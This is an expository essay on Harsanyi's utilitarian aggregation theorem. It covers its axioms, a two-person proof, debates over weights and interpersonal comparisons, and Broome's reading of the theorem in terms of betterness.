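# What utilitarian aggregation theorems establish: a ranking of outcomes or a rule for choosing

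## Ranking outcomes and choosing between them

The economist John Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem in 1955. It concerns how the good of individual people combines into the good of a group. The theorem assumes that each person's evaluation of risky options and the evaluation made on behalf of the group both satisfy expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. It also assumes that the group evaluation agrees with the members whenever they are unanimous. Together, these assumptions imply that the value of an option for the group is a weighted sum of its utilities for the individuals.

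Utilitarians since Bentham had added up people's happiness with very little argument for doing so. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham tells readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects but never defends the summing, and that Mill doesn't explicitly say he is summing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding, and call his work a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century.

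Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present Harsanyi's theorem as a claim about value, with no mention of choice. They say that, given the premises, one option is better than another if and only if the sum of the utility numbers that individuals assign to it is higher. Popular versions often present adding up utilities as the only reasonable way for a group to decide. One example is the online post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. (CEV is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to have a powerful AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) The post assumes that every person and the AI are rational in the sense of expected utility theory, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options on which everyone agrees. It concludes that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities,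 and warns that an AI built in any other way can make a choice that is bad for every member of the population.

The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, but the post also moves from what the AI prefers to what it does. None of its three numbered assumptions states that step. The word "rational" implies it, since most readers take a rational agent to be one that picks whatever it ranks highest. That may be a fair assumption about an agent choosing on its own behalf. Whether an agent that ranks outcomes by what is better for everybody must also pick the highest-ranked one is an ethical question that the theorem's premises don't address.

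### The three parts of utilitarianism

Greaves divides textbook utilitarianism into a claim about what is good for a person (pleasure, or happiness), a claim about how personal good combines (overall goodness is the sum of everyone's well-being) and a claim about action (one ought to bring about as much good as possible). One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied desires, or of knowledge and friendship, can still measure overall goodness by adding up well-being. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, reject simply adding up well-being but may keep the other two claims. Someone can also grant that five killings are worse than one and still deny that anyone may kill one innocent person to prevent the five.

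Harsanyi's theorem bears on the claim about combining people's well-being. It has no premise about the nature of well-being, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, and none about what anyone ought to do. Even on combining, the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself, because its utility numbers come from rankings of risky options and a utilitarian has to argue that they also measure well-being. Throughout *Probability in Ethics*, McCarthy asks when one risky option is better than another and treats the question of which one people ought to bring about as separate.

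### Outcomes, lotteries and betterness

An outcome is a full description of how things turn out for everyone concerned. People can seldom choose an outcome directly. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, sunshine and rain are equally likely, and a person can either take an umbrella and be sure to stay dry, or travel light and face an even chance of getting wet. A lottery represents such an option by assigning each of finitely many outcomes a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. The notation [p₁, x₁; …; pₘ, xₘ] stands for the lottery that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. Travelling light is [½, dry; ½, wet], and taking the umbrella is [1, dry]. Every outcome can be written as a lottery that yields it with probability 1, so any ranking of lotteries includes a ranking of outcomes.

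The betterness relation, written ≽, holds between lotteries L and M when L is at least as good as M. L is better than M (L ≻ M) when L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, and the two are equally good (L ∼ M) when both L ≽ M and M ≽ L. A subscript marks betterness for one person, so L ≽ᵢ M means that L is at least as good as M for person i.

Harsanyi wrote about preferences. Greaves, McCarthy, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk restate his argument in terms of betterness. McCarthy distinguishes preference from betterness using Hume's claim that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Even if Hume was right, the destruction is not better than the scratching, so a theory of rational preference need not be a theory of what is better.

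A complete ordering is a transitive ranking that compares every pair: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. A partial ordering is also transitive but may leave some pairs uncompared. The relation "at least as good for everyone" is an example, since it goes quiet as soon as one person gains and another loses. Both kinds allow ties. (Labels vary. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "partial order" and "complete ordering" for relations in which no two distinct options tie.)

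### The axioms and what they deliver

Write αL + (1−α)N for the lottery that gives L with probability α and N otherwise. In McCarthy's formulation, expected utility theory rests on these conditions, which apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

- Ordering: ≽ is a complete ordering of lotteries.
- Independence: for any α strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1−α)N ≽ αM + (1−α)N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αL + (1−α)N ≻ M and M ≻ βL + (1−β)N.

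The usual argument for independence uses a biased coin. A person chooses between two mixtures, one that gives her L on heads and one that gives her M. Both give her N on tails, so that outcome gives her no reason to favour either. If L is better than M, the mixture containing L should therefore be better too. Continuity rules out goods so valuable that no chance of losing them is small enough to accept. For example, if $1,000 is better than $100 and $100 is better than $10, then some lottery that almost guarantees $1,000, with perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of $10 instead, is better than $100 for certain.

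John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a relation meeting these conditions has a numerical representation. There is a function u on outcomes such that, for L = [p₁, x₁; …; pₘ, xₘ] and M = [q₁, y₁; …; qₙ, yₙ],

L ≽ M if and only if p₁u(x₁) + … + pₘu(xₘ) ≥ q₁u(y₁) + … + qₙu(yₙ).

These numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Another function v represents the same preferences by expected utility exactly when v = au + b for some a > 0, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use fruit to illustrate how the numbers are assigned. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and set their utilities at 1 and 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability s at which she is indifferent between a strawberry for sure and a lottery giving a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If s is ½, a strawberry's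 utility is halfway between those of a coconut and a banana. If she would give up the strawberry for a one-in-ten chance of a banana and a coconut otherwise, s is no more than 0.1.

A ranking of sure outcomes doesn't determine how an outcome compares with a lottery over the others. That requires a ranking of lotteries. Suppose three outcomes are ranked x ≻ y ≻ z, with u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0. As McCarthy observes, u(y) = 0.9 and u(y) = 0.1 fit that ranking equally well, but y is better than an even chance of x or z on the first assignment and worse on the second.

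The last premise connects persons to the group. Ex ante Pareto requires that if a lottery is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and that if it is also better for someone, it is better overall:

- if L ≽ᵢ M for every i, then L ≽ M;
- if, in addition, L ≻ᵢ M for some i, then L ≻ M.

"Ex ante" means that the comparison looks at each person's chances before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. Now suppose that ≽ and every ≽ᵢ satisfy the expected utility axioms and that ex ante Pareto holds. Harsanyi's theorem, whose proof needs little beyond repeatedly swapping equally good lotteries for one another, then supplies positive weights w₁, …, wₙ such that

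L ≽ M if and only if w₁U₁(L) + … + wₙUₙ(L) ≥ w₁U₁(M) + … + wₙUₙ(M),

where Uᵢ(L) is the expected utility of L for person i. Premises and conclusion alike compare lotteries two at a time. Nowhere is there a set of available options with somebody picking from it.

### Choice rules

A choice rule C takes each non-empty set S of available options and returns C(S), a non-empty subset of S containing the options that may be chosen. Under the most familiar rule, which is to choose the best, C(S) contains every option in S that is at least as good as every other option in S. Someone who accepts the ranking might also follow a different rule.

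Suppose a council can bring clean water to a village in three ways. Option x runs a pipe across a farmer's land against her will and has a total utility of 10, counting her loss. Option y takes the pipe around the farm, reaches fewer houses and totals 8. Option z, a few new wells, totals 3. By total utility, x ≻ y ≻ z. One councillor wants the best option. A second will accept anything that totals at least 7, or the best available if nothing does. A third wants the best option that violates no right, and ignores rights only if every option violates one.

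| Choice rule | From {x, y, z} | From {y, z} | From {x, z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | x | y | x |
| Take any that is good enough | x or y | y | x |
| Take the best that violates no right | y | y | z |

The councillors can agree on every comparison of total utility and still vote differently. Each of them chooses the best outcome by *some* ranking. The second behaves as if x and y were tied, and the third as if x were at the bottom. Those are not rankings by total utility, and an argument that total utility measures overall goodness does not by itself refute the second or the third councillor.

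*The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models from the judgements of people with different tastes, illustrates the gap between ranking outcomes and choosing between them. It cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify summing users' utilities. It then sets the model's policy, the probability of each possible response, by maximising expected utility minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Harsanyi's theorem supports the sum but not the penalty, which needs a separate justification.

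Some choice rules also cannot be described as choosing the best outcomes by any ranking. Suppose a rule chooses only x from {x, y} but only y from {x, y, z}. If the rule chose the best outcomes, rejecting y from the pair would mean that y is not at least as good as x, but choosing y from the three would mean that it is. No relation can satisfy both conditions, even if it is incomplete or cyclic.

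Sensible people can violate property α, the condition that an option chosen from a larger set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choices satisfy the condition if taking the last piece of fruit and taking an apple while an orange remains count as different outcomes. That redescription is plausible for Erna, but if every difference between sets counted, no option would appear in two sets and property α would rule nothing out, so someone has to decide which differences matter. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a similar point in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), arguing that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent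 without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Whole moral theories raise the same problem. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines "maximising the good" precisely and shows that several sorts of moral theory cannot take that form. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a very large class of moral theories by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. This lets them describe a theory without first assuming that it maximises anything.

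### Four positions on the theorem

Mongin (1994) found much disagreement about the theorem's significance, with the economist Peter Hammond partly supportive and Sen prominent among the opponents. The philosopher John Broome, whom Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow, takes the theorem to be about which outcomes and lotteries are better overall. Sen and the economist John Weymark think it provides only a way to represent a ranking. As Karni and Weymark put the objection, the expected utility axioms only restrict how a preference relation ranks pairs of lotteries, whereas utilitarianism needs comparisons of gains and losses between people. Hammond and the economist Roger Myerson reach utilitarian conclusions from conditions on choice itself. On the last view, no ranking of outcomes determines what anyone ought to do without a further principle. The same thought appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia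 of Philosophy's entry on consequentializing, as the objection that an act can have the highest-ranked outcome without being the act one ought to perform.

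## Harsanyi's theorem: premises, proof and what it leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) is weaker than the version above. It assumes the expected utility axioms for each member and for the group, but its unanimity premise covers only indifference: if two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. These assumptions make the group's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, but they don't ensure that the weights are positive. Harsanyi adds in a note that formally ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate.

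Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses the later results into a single theorem. Let U be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for the group ranking and U₁, …, Uₙ such functions for the members. Then

U = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where the constant b makes no difference to any comparison. What one can say about the weights a₁, …, aₙ depends on the unanimity condition.

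| Condition | What it requires | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If L ∼ᵢ M for every i, then L ∼ M | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | If L ≽ᵢ M for every i, then L ≽ M | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | Semistrong Pareto, and L ≻ M if also L ≻ᵢ M for some i | Positive |

Strong Pareto is another name for ex ante Pareto. A group of two, Ann and Bob, shows how the Pareto conditions differ. The function U = U_Ann − U_Bob satisfies Pareto indifference, even though it falls when Bob's utility rises and Ann's stays the same. Semistrong Pareto rules out that function but permits U = U_Ann, which gives Bob's utility no weight, while strong Pareto rules out both.

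The weights need not be unique. If Ann and Bob have the same utility function, then U_Ann, ½U_Ann + ½U_Bob and 2U_Ann − U_Bob are all the same function, so the group ranking gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. (In such cases the table means that at least one set of weights has the signs shown.) Uniqueness requires a condition called independent prospects, which says that for each person there are two lotteries that differ in value for that person and for nobody else. Suppose L and M are such a pair for Ann. Then U(L) − U(M) equals Ann's weight times U_Ann(L) − U_Ann(M), so her weight is the ratio of the two differences. Everyone else's weight is determined in the same way. The weights are then unique up to a common scaling factor, which remains open because the unit of U is arbitrary.

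Harsanyi's premise that individuals' preferences satisfy the axioms is an idealisation. He grants that people's actual preferences between risky prospects may violate the axioms, for instance out of a "love of danger", and suggests using instead the preferences they would have with perfect information, logic and care.

### The proof for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. Pairs list Ann's fruit first. On the group's scale, (coconut, coconut) has utility 0 and (banana, banana) has utility 1. They want to find x, the group utility of (apple, strawberry).

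1. Neither person can do better than a banana or worse than a coconut, so by ex ante Pareto (apple, strawberry) lies between the two endpoints. The expected utility axioms then guarantee exactly one probability x for which (apple, strawberry) is as good as [x, (banana, banana); 1−x, (coconut, coconut)].

2. Leave Bob with a coconut. By the definition of a, an apple is as good for Ann as a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob is unaffected, so by Pareto (apple, coconut) ∼ [a, (banana, coconut); 1−a, (coconut, coconut)].

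3. Let w be the group utility of (banana, coconut). Independence allows anyone to replace (banana, coconut) inside that lottery with the equally good [w, (banana, banana); 1−w, (coconut, coconut)]. The result yields two bananas with probability a × w, so the group utility of (apple, coconut) is aw.

4. The same reasoning for Bob, with v as the group utility of (coconut, banana), gives (coconut, strawberry) a group utility of sv.

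5. Now compare two lotteries. L gives (apple, strawberry) or (coconut, coconut) with equal chances. M gives (apple, coconut) or (coconut, strawberry) with equal chances. Either way Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By Pareto, L ∼ M.

6. Replace each outcome in L and M with its equivalent in terms of the endpoints. L then yields two bananas with probability ½x, and M with probability ½aw + ½sv. When two lotteries have the same two possible outcomes, the better lottery is the one that makes the better outcome more likely. Since L and M are equally good, the probabilities must match, and x = aw + sv.

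If a = 0.5, s = 0.8, w = 0.6 and v = 0.4, the group utility of (apple, strawberry) is 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62. The two weights always add up to 1 on this scale, because when a = s = 1, x equals w + v and is the group utility of (banana, banana), which is 1. Both weights are positive, because (banana, coconut) is better for Ann than (coconut, coconut) and no worse for Bob, while (coconut, banana) is better for Bob and no worse for Ann. The group utility of a lottery is the expected value of the group utilities of its outcomes, so the formula also holds for lotteries, as w·U_Ann + (1−w)·U_Bob.

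The multiplication and the addition come from the probability calculus. A chance a of a chance w is a chance aw, and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive routes to the same outcome add. Independence permits the substitutions that turn these facts about probability into facts about value. Pareto connects the group scale with Ann's and Bob's, and it allows the move from an outcome in which both receive something to a lottery in which only one of them does.

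Neither premise is enough alone, because each is satisfied by a rule whose ranking no weighted sum of utilities can reproduce. The first rule takes the square root of each person's expected utility and adds the results. It satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates independence, which requires a toss between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as either. If Ann and Bob have utilities (1, 0) in one outcome and (0, 1) in another, the rule gives each outcome a value of 1 but gives a fair coin toss between them about 1.41. The second rule adds the square roots of the utilities within each outcome and then takes the expected value. It satisfies every expected utility axiom but violates Pareto. It values (0.5, 0) for sure at about 0.71 and an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 0) at only 0.5, although the two are equally good for Ann and for Bob.

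A critic of the theorem who cares about equality will probably object to the comparison of L with M. Under L, Ann and Bob either both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under M, exactly one of them is disappointed. The critic can think L better even though each person's chances are the same under both, and so reject ex ante Pareto for risky options while keeping it for sure outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk attribute objections of this kind to Rabinowicz, to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, and to Adler and Sanchirico. A critic who objects in this way has to give up the claim that two lotteries are equally good overall whenever they are equally good for every person.

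The fruit proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless because ethical theory can consider merely possible situations.

The theorem holds even without it. Each lottery corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for Ann and Bob. By Pareto indifference, lotteries at the same point are equally good, so the group utility depends only on the point. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries has a point halfway between theirs and a group utility halfway between theirs, and the same pattern holds for every other proportion. A function that behaves like this on a convex set of points must be a weighted sum of the coordinates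 plus a constant. This argument is shorter and more general, but it shows less about what the weights are and doesn't guarantee that they are unique.

### The ordering that the theorem takes for granted

Harsanyi's theorem starts from a group ranking that already compares every pair of lotteries, and shows what form that ranking must have if it satisfies the premises. A voting rule, by contrast, produces a ranking from ballots. Harsanyi's first postulate, taken from the economist Jacob Marschak, is that preference establishes a complete ordering of all prospects. He always uses "social" preferences to mean one individual's value judgements about social welfare, so the group ranking is that individual's. Two people can accept every premise and hold different orderings that are both consistent with the theorem.

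The fruit proof uses completeness to define the number w. The definition assumes there is a fact about how (banana, coconut) compares with every lottery between two bananas and two coconuts, in other words about how much Ann's gain counts against Bob's loss. Someone who thinks there is no such fact will not accept that w exists, and the proof cannot continue without it.

Orderings that satisfy all the premises are easy to construct, since ranking lotteries by a weighted sum with any positive weights produces one. The theorem doesn't show that any of these orderings correctly ranks which lotteries are better. That conclusion needs a separate argument for completeness, and Hammond and Myerson look for one in conditions on choice. Mongin observes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994) that completeness plays only a limited part in his proof, and he suggests trying to do without it. Danan,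 Gajdos and Tallon later studied aggregation with incomplete preferences, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts.

### Ann, Bob and a compromise

Suppose there are three outcomes, with Ann's utility first: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6). Ann gets everything she wants in A and Bob does in B. C is a compromise that gives each of them a bit more than half. With weight w on Ann and 1−w on Bob, the group utilities are

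- A: w × 1 + (1−w) × 0 = w
- B: w × 0 + (1−w) × 1 = 1−w
- C: 0.6w + 0.6(1−w) = 0.6
- a fair coin toss between A and B: ½w + ½(1−w) = 0.5

C therefore beats the coin toss for every w, but it beats A only if w is below 0.6 and B only if w is above 0.4.

| Weight on Ann | A | B | C | Coin toss | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | B, C, coin toss, A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | C, then the other three tied |
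| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A, C, coin toss, B |

Pareto alone ranks C above a coin toss between A and B, since each person has an expected utility of 0.6 from C and 0.5 from the toss. Harsanyi's theorem also restricts how the remaining comparisons fit together. Pareto alone allows someone to rank both A and B above C, but Harsanyi's premises rule this out, because A can rank above C only if w is above 0.6, and B only if w is below 0.4. The same result follows without weights. If A and B were both at least as good as C, then by independence a toss between them would be at least as good as C, which contradicts Pareto because the toss is worse for everybody.

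A person who accepts the premises can therefore think A, B or C best, but can't rank C last or tied for last. If Ann and Bob must have one of the three outcomes and a coin toss isn't an option, the premises alone don't identify the best one.

### Fixing the weights

Setting w at 0.5 can't be called fair until Ann's and Bob's utilities share a unit, because "equal weights" has no meaning without one. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten, which only changes their unit, B becomes (0, 10) and C becomes (0.6, 6). The ranking that equal weights represented before now needs a weight of 0.5 on Ann and 0.05 on Bob. We can also choose units that make every weight 1, so every ranking that the theorem allows, however strongly it favours Ann, is an unweighted sum on some pair of scales.

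Impartiality can do the job if well-being is comparable between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the principle as follows: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of well-being, they are equally good. Take any two levels of well-being, k and m, and choose units so that the weights are 1. An outcome with Ann at k and Bob at m is then as good as one with Ann at m and Bob at k, so

U_Ann(k) + U_Bob(m) = U_Ann(m) + U_Bob(k).

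If k is fixed and m varies, Bob's utility at each level m must equal Ann's utility at that level plus a constant, and the constant cancels in every comparison. The same scale therefore works for both people. In the example, if utilities of 0 and 1 each represent the same level of well-being for Ann as for Bob, then A and B differ only in who is at which level. They are equally good, so w is 0.5 and C is best.

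The result depends entirely on that condition. Suppose Ann's scale runs from severe illness to health, and Bob's from a slightly dull afternoon to a pleasant one. Then A and B differ in more than who is at which level, so impartiality gives no reason to think they are equally good.

Harsanyi used induction to match people's levels. He held that if two people show no observable difference, inductive logic rules out the hypothesis that one has a greater capacity for satisfaction, because that hypothesis is gratuitous. He noted that identical preferences over lotteries aren't enough, because they don't fix the zero and the unit of each person's utility. Where people differ observably, he thought the inference less compelling but still legitimate. He also acknowledged that postulates can keep other considerations from influencing the relative weights only to the extent that utility comparisons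 have an objective basis independent of anyone's value judgements.

Sen objected that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem can depend on the particular utility functions being added. If Bob's tastes changed, the theorem might yield unrelated weights, and a formula whose weights shift with people's tastes isn't utilitarianism. Mongin replies by proving a version for all possible lists of individual utility functions at once. He assumes that the group ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities from those two. With Pareto indifference and the expected utility axioms, this yields the same weights for every list. Adding anonymity, the condition that it makes no difference which person has which utility function, makes the weights equal. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin reach equal weights while keeping people's preferences fixed and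 varying only the numbers that represent them. Both proofs answer Sen's point about shifting weights, but neither supplies a common unit. Anonymity treats Ann's 5 and Bob's 5 as interchangeable, which is reasonable only if the numbers already mean the same thing for both of them.

Others build the common unit into the procedure. Relative utilitarianism sets each person's utility at 1 for their best alternative and 0 for their worst, then adds the utilities. Karni and Weymark derive equal weights for it from a single list of utilities, which Mongin had claimed was impossible. The normalisation gives the man with the dull afternoon as much influence as the woman with the severe illness, which is hard to defend if one believes that more is at stake for her. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) instead supposes that each person has an alternative outside the menu that is comparable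 with the others' outside alternatives. If the planner is indifferent between these alternatives, equal weights follow for the options on the menu. This indifference plays the same role as the judgement that A and B are equally good.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that the weights are indeterminate because there are many valid choices of a common unit. If the unit is a bundle of goods, a person's weight is 1 divided by the rate at which her utility rises as she gets more of the bundle. If a little more bread raises Ann's utility at a rate of 2 and Bob's at a rate of 4, their weights are ½ and ¼. If the rates for medicine are reversed, a planner who measures in medicine gives Bob twice Ann's weight instead of half. Expected utility theory provides no reason to prefer either unit.

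### Whether the theorem needs comparisons between people

Writers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem, like utilitarianism itself, relies on comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Harsanyi thought it didn't. He drew an analogy with statistics, where a rational person who satisfies certain postulates must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even without the evidence to do so objectively. Similarly, he argued, a rational and impartial person must act as if she compared utilities between people.

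Broome holds that the theorem presupposes interpersonal comparisons because it requires the group ranking to be complete. A complete ranking includes pairs of outcomes that differ in that Ann does better and Bob does worse, and nobody can rank those without weighing one change against the other. In the example, anyone who ranks A against C has already decided whether Ann's loss of 0.4 outweighs Bob's gain of 0.6. Mongin mostly agrees, and thinks this answers the charge that the theorem is circular, because the premises assume only that comparisons are possible in some form, and the theorem shows that they must take the utilitarian form. He doubts, though, that completeness is the only source of the presupposition, since an observer with a consistent partial ranking would also be making some comparisons.

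The philosopher Richard Jeffrey drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 1971. He argued that Harsanyi's work lets one derive a full set of comparisons from people's own rankings and a social ranking that one judges to be fair. On this view, if the ranking judged fair has w = 0.7, a unit on Ann's scale is worth 7/3 of a unit on Bob's. The judgement of fairness is needed because w = 0.7 could reflect either a belief that Ann has more at stake or favouritism towards her, and the ranking is the same in both cases.

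Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argues that the theorem neither presupposes interpersonal comparisons nor yields them. He proposes treating the weights as dimensional constants, which are numbers with units. Prices on a grocery bill are an example. Two kilograms of apples at $3 per kilogram and 4 litres of milk at $1 per litre come to $10, and nobody has to decide whether a kilogram is more than a litre. Likewise, one weight can convert Ann's well-being into overall value and another can convert Bob's, although neither person's well-being is greater or less than the other's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, and remark that adding the goods of different people directly would be as nonsensical as adding lengths and masses.

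The proposal also helps with an impossibility result of Mongin's. He considers rules that assign a group ranking to every possible list of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and requires that rescaling one person's utilities never change the group ranking, as seems right if the scales aren't comparable. Given strong Pareto and the assumption that the ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities from those two, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. A sum with fixed positive weights on Ann's and Bob's utilities fails the rescaling requirement because, if Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 1, the total change can be positive or negative depending on the units. But if the weights carry units, they change along with the scale, just as the number in a price changes when it is converted from litres to gallons, and the ranking stays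 the same.

Nebel's reading seems right for the bare theorem. The proof uses the group value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, but it never compares how well off they are. Broome is still right that the complete ranking contains judgements about whose gain matters more. Those judgements are about overall value, and reading them as judgements about who gains more well-being takes a further step. Without comparisons of well-being between people, however, the argument from impartiality cannot be made, because nobody can say that A and B differ only in who has which level of well-being. A defender of the theorem can do without these comparisons and find another source for the weights, or accept them and use them to argue for equal weights.

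### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had proved a different utilitarian theorem in 1953, which assumes impartiality. In it, one outcome is better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it given an equal chance of being in anyone's place, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. For such an observer, outcome A in the example is an even chance of being Ann at utility 1 or Bob at utility 0. Since the observer satisfies the expected utility axioms, and agrees with Ann about lotteries faced as Ann and with Bob about lotteries faced as Bob, the value of any outcome is half of Ann's utility plus half of Bob's, each first converted to the observer's own scale. This conversion can make the weights on their original utilities unequal. If the observer sees a gap of 0.9 between Ann's worst and best outcomes and a gap of only 0.3 between Bob's, Ann's utilities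 count three times as much. That corresponds to w = 0.75, so A is better than C despite the equal chance of being either person. Harsanyi thought that this theorem revealed more about the nature of morality than the aggregation theorem, but that the aggregation theorem had the advantage of much weaker philosophical assumptions.

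## Broome's reading: a theorem about which outcomes are better

Harsanyi stated his theorem in terms of preferences. Broome (1987), in *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, keeps the mathematics but reinterprets the theorem as a claim about how general good depends on the good of individuals. *Weighing Goods* (1991) develops that reading at book length.

Economists designed expected utility theory for preferences, but as Broome (1993) points out in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, it is only a formal structure, so its theorems hold for any relation that satisfies the axioms. Each of Harsanyi's premises can therefore be restated in terms of goodness.

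| | About preference | About betterness |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms | For each person, "at least as good for her as" satisfies the axioms |
| Group | Social preferences satisfy the axioms | "At least as good as" satisfies the axioms |
| Pareto | If nobody prefers M to L and someone prefers L to M, society prefers L | If L is at least as good as M for everyone and better for someone, L is better |
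| Conclusion | Social preferences follow a weighted sum of numbers representing what people prefer | Betterness follows a weighted sum of numbers representing what is better for people |

Suppose Ann prefers bananas to strawberries but doesn't know she is allergic to bananas. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the preference version ranks (banana, coconut) above (strawberry, coconut), because Ann prefers it and Bob is indifferent. In the version about goodness, (strawberry, coconut) is better because it is better for Ann. Harsanyi could reply that Ann would choose the strawberry if she knew about her allergy, and that her informed preferences are what count. The two versions would then agree about this example, so Broome needs an argument that also works against the use of informed preferences.

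Broome calls his reading more general because it applies whether or not a person's preferences determine her good. He is equally neutral on that question in *General and Personal Good*. In *Weighing Goods* he expects economists to suspect paternalism, and answers that merely speaking of a person's good is not paternalistic. That seems right, since judging that a strawberry would be better for Ann doesn't permit anyone to take away her banana. The word "utility" adds to the confusion because, as Broome complains in *Lessons from economics*, economists use it sometimes for a person's good and sometimes for numbers that represent her preferences. He would keep only the second use.

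### The case against preference-based utilitarianism

*Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, Broome's chapter in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), examines what he calls preferencism, the view that people's preferences entirely determine what is good for each of them and what is good overall. He sets aside intuitions about what is good for people, which a reforming utilitarian could dismiss, and asks whether the view is coherent.

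Harsanyi's own premises, which are about preferences, cannot all be true when people disagree about probabilities. Broome cites this formal result without proving it. He thinks there is no objective probability that Scotland will leave the United Kingdom, for example, and that rational, well-informed people may assign different ones. He gives up the Pareto principle for lotteries and keeps it for outcomes. Preferencists can then no longer derive addition from the theorem and need another argument for it. Broome doesn't think this defeats preferencism, because it is mainly a view about individual good. The version of the theorem about goodness can avoid the problem, because what is better for Ann need not depend on what Ann believes, so the same probabilities can apply to everybody.

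A preferencist must also explain preference without mentioning goodness. Broome prefers getting up early on Saturdays to lying in bed, though he sometimes stays in bed. "Prefers" here means that he thinks getting up would be better for him. A belief that something is better can't be what makes it better, so the preferencist has to define preferences as dispositions to choose. Requiring preferences to be calm and well informed makes this harder, because people who think calmly about their lives tend to ask what would be good for them. The preferencist has to rule that question out and require that the person picture the alternatives accurately and then simply find herself preferring one.

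Adding requires amounts as well as rankings, and Broome lets the preferencist derive the amounts from preferences between lotteries. If Ann is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability ⅓ and C with probability ⅔, her preference for A over B counts as twice as strong as her preference for B over C. Other scales would fit her preferences equally well, but Broome finds this one natural enough to adopt, while Sen and Weymark do not.

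In Broome's view, preferencism fails when it must compare strengths of preference between people. Harsanyi based these comparisons on extended preferences, which are preferences between living one life with one person's characteristics and living another life with someone else's. Anyone with a full set of extended preferences can place every life on a single scale. But Broome would rather have a philosopher's life and characteristics than an economist's, and he imagines that many economists would prefer the reverse. So their scales differ, and a preferencist has no grounds for choosing between them.

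Harsanyi held that everyone's extended preferences are the same once we understand them properly. He argued that differences in preference have causes, and that the differences would disappear if people included those causes in the lives they compare. Broome replies that even if being born under different star signs led people to value different careers, adding the sign to the description of each life would give them no reason to agree about which life to prefer.

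Broome also presents a dilemma for preferencism. If there is no truth about whether a philosopher's life is better than an economist's, two fully informed people can still disagree. If there is a truth, and informed people agree because they recognise it, then the goodness of the life explains their preference, which is the opposite of what preferencism claims.

One of Harsanyi's examples supports Broome. To compare what he would gain from a new car with what a friend would gain from a new sailboat, Harsanyi asks how much utility he would get from the boat if he had his friend's hobby and skill. He seems to be estimating how much good the boat would do, before he considers any preference.

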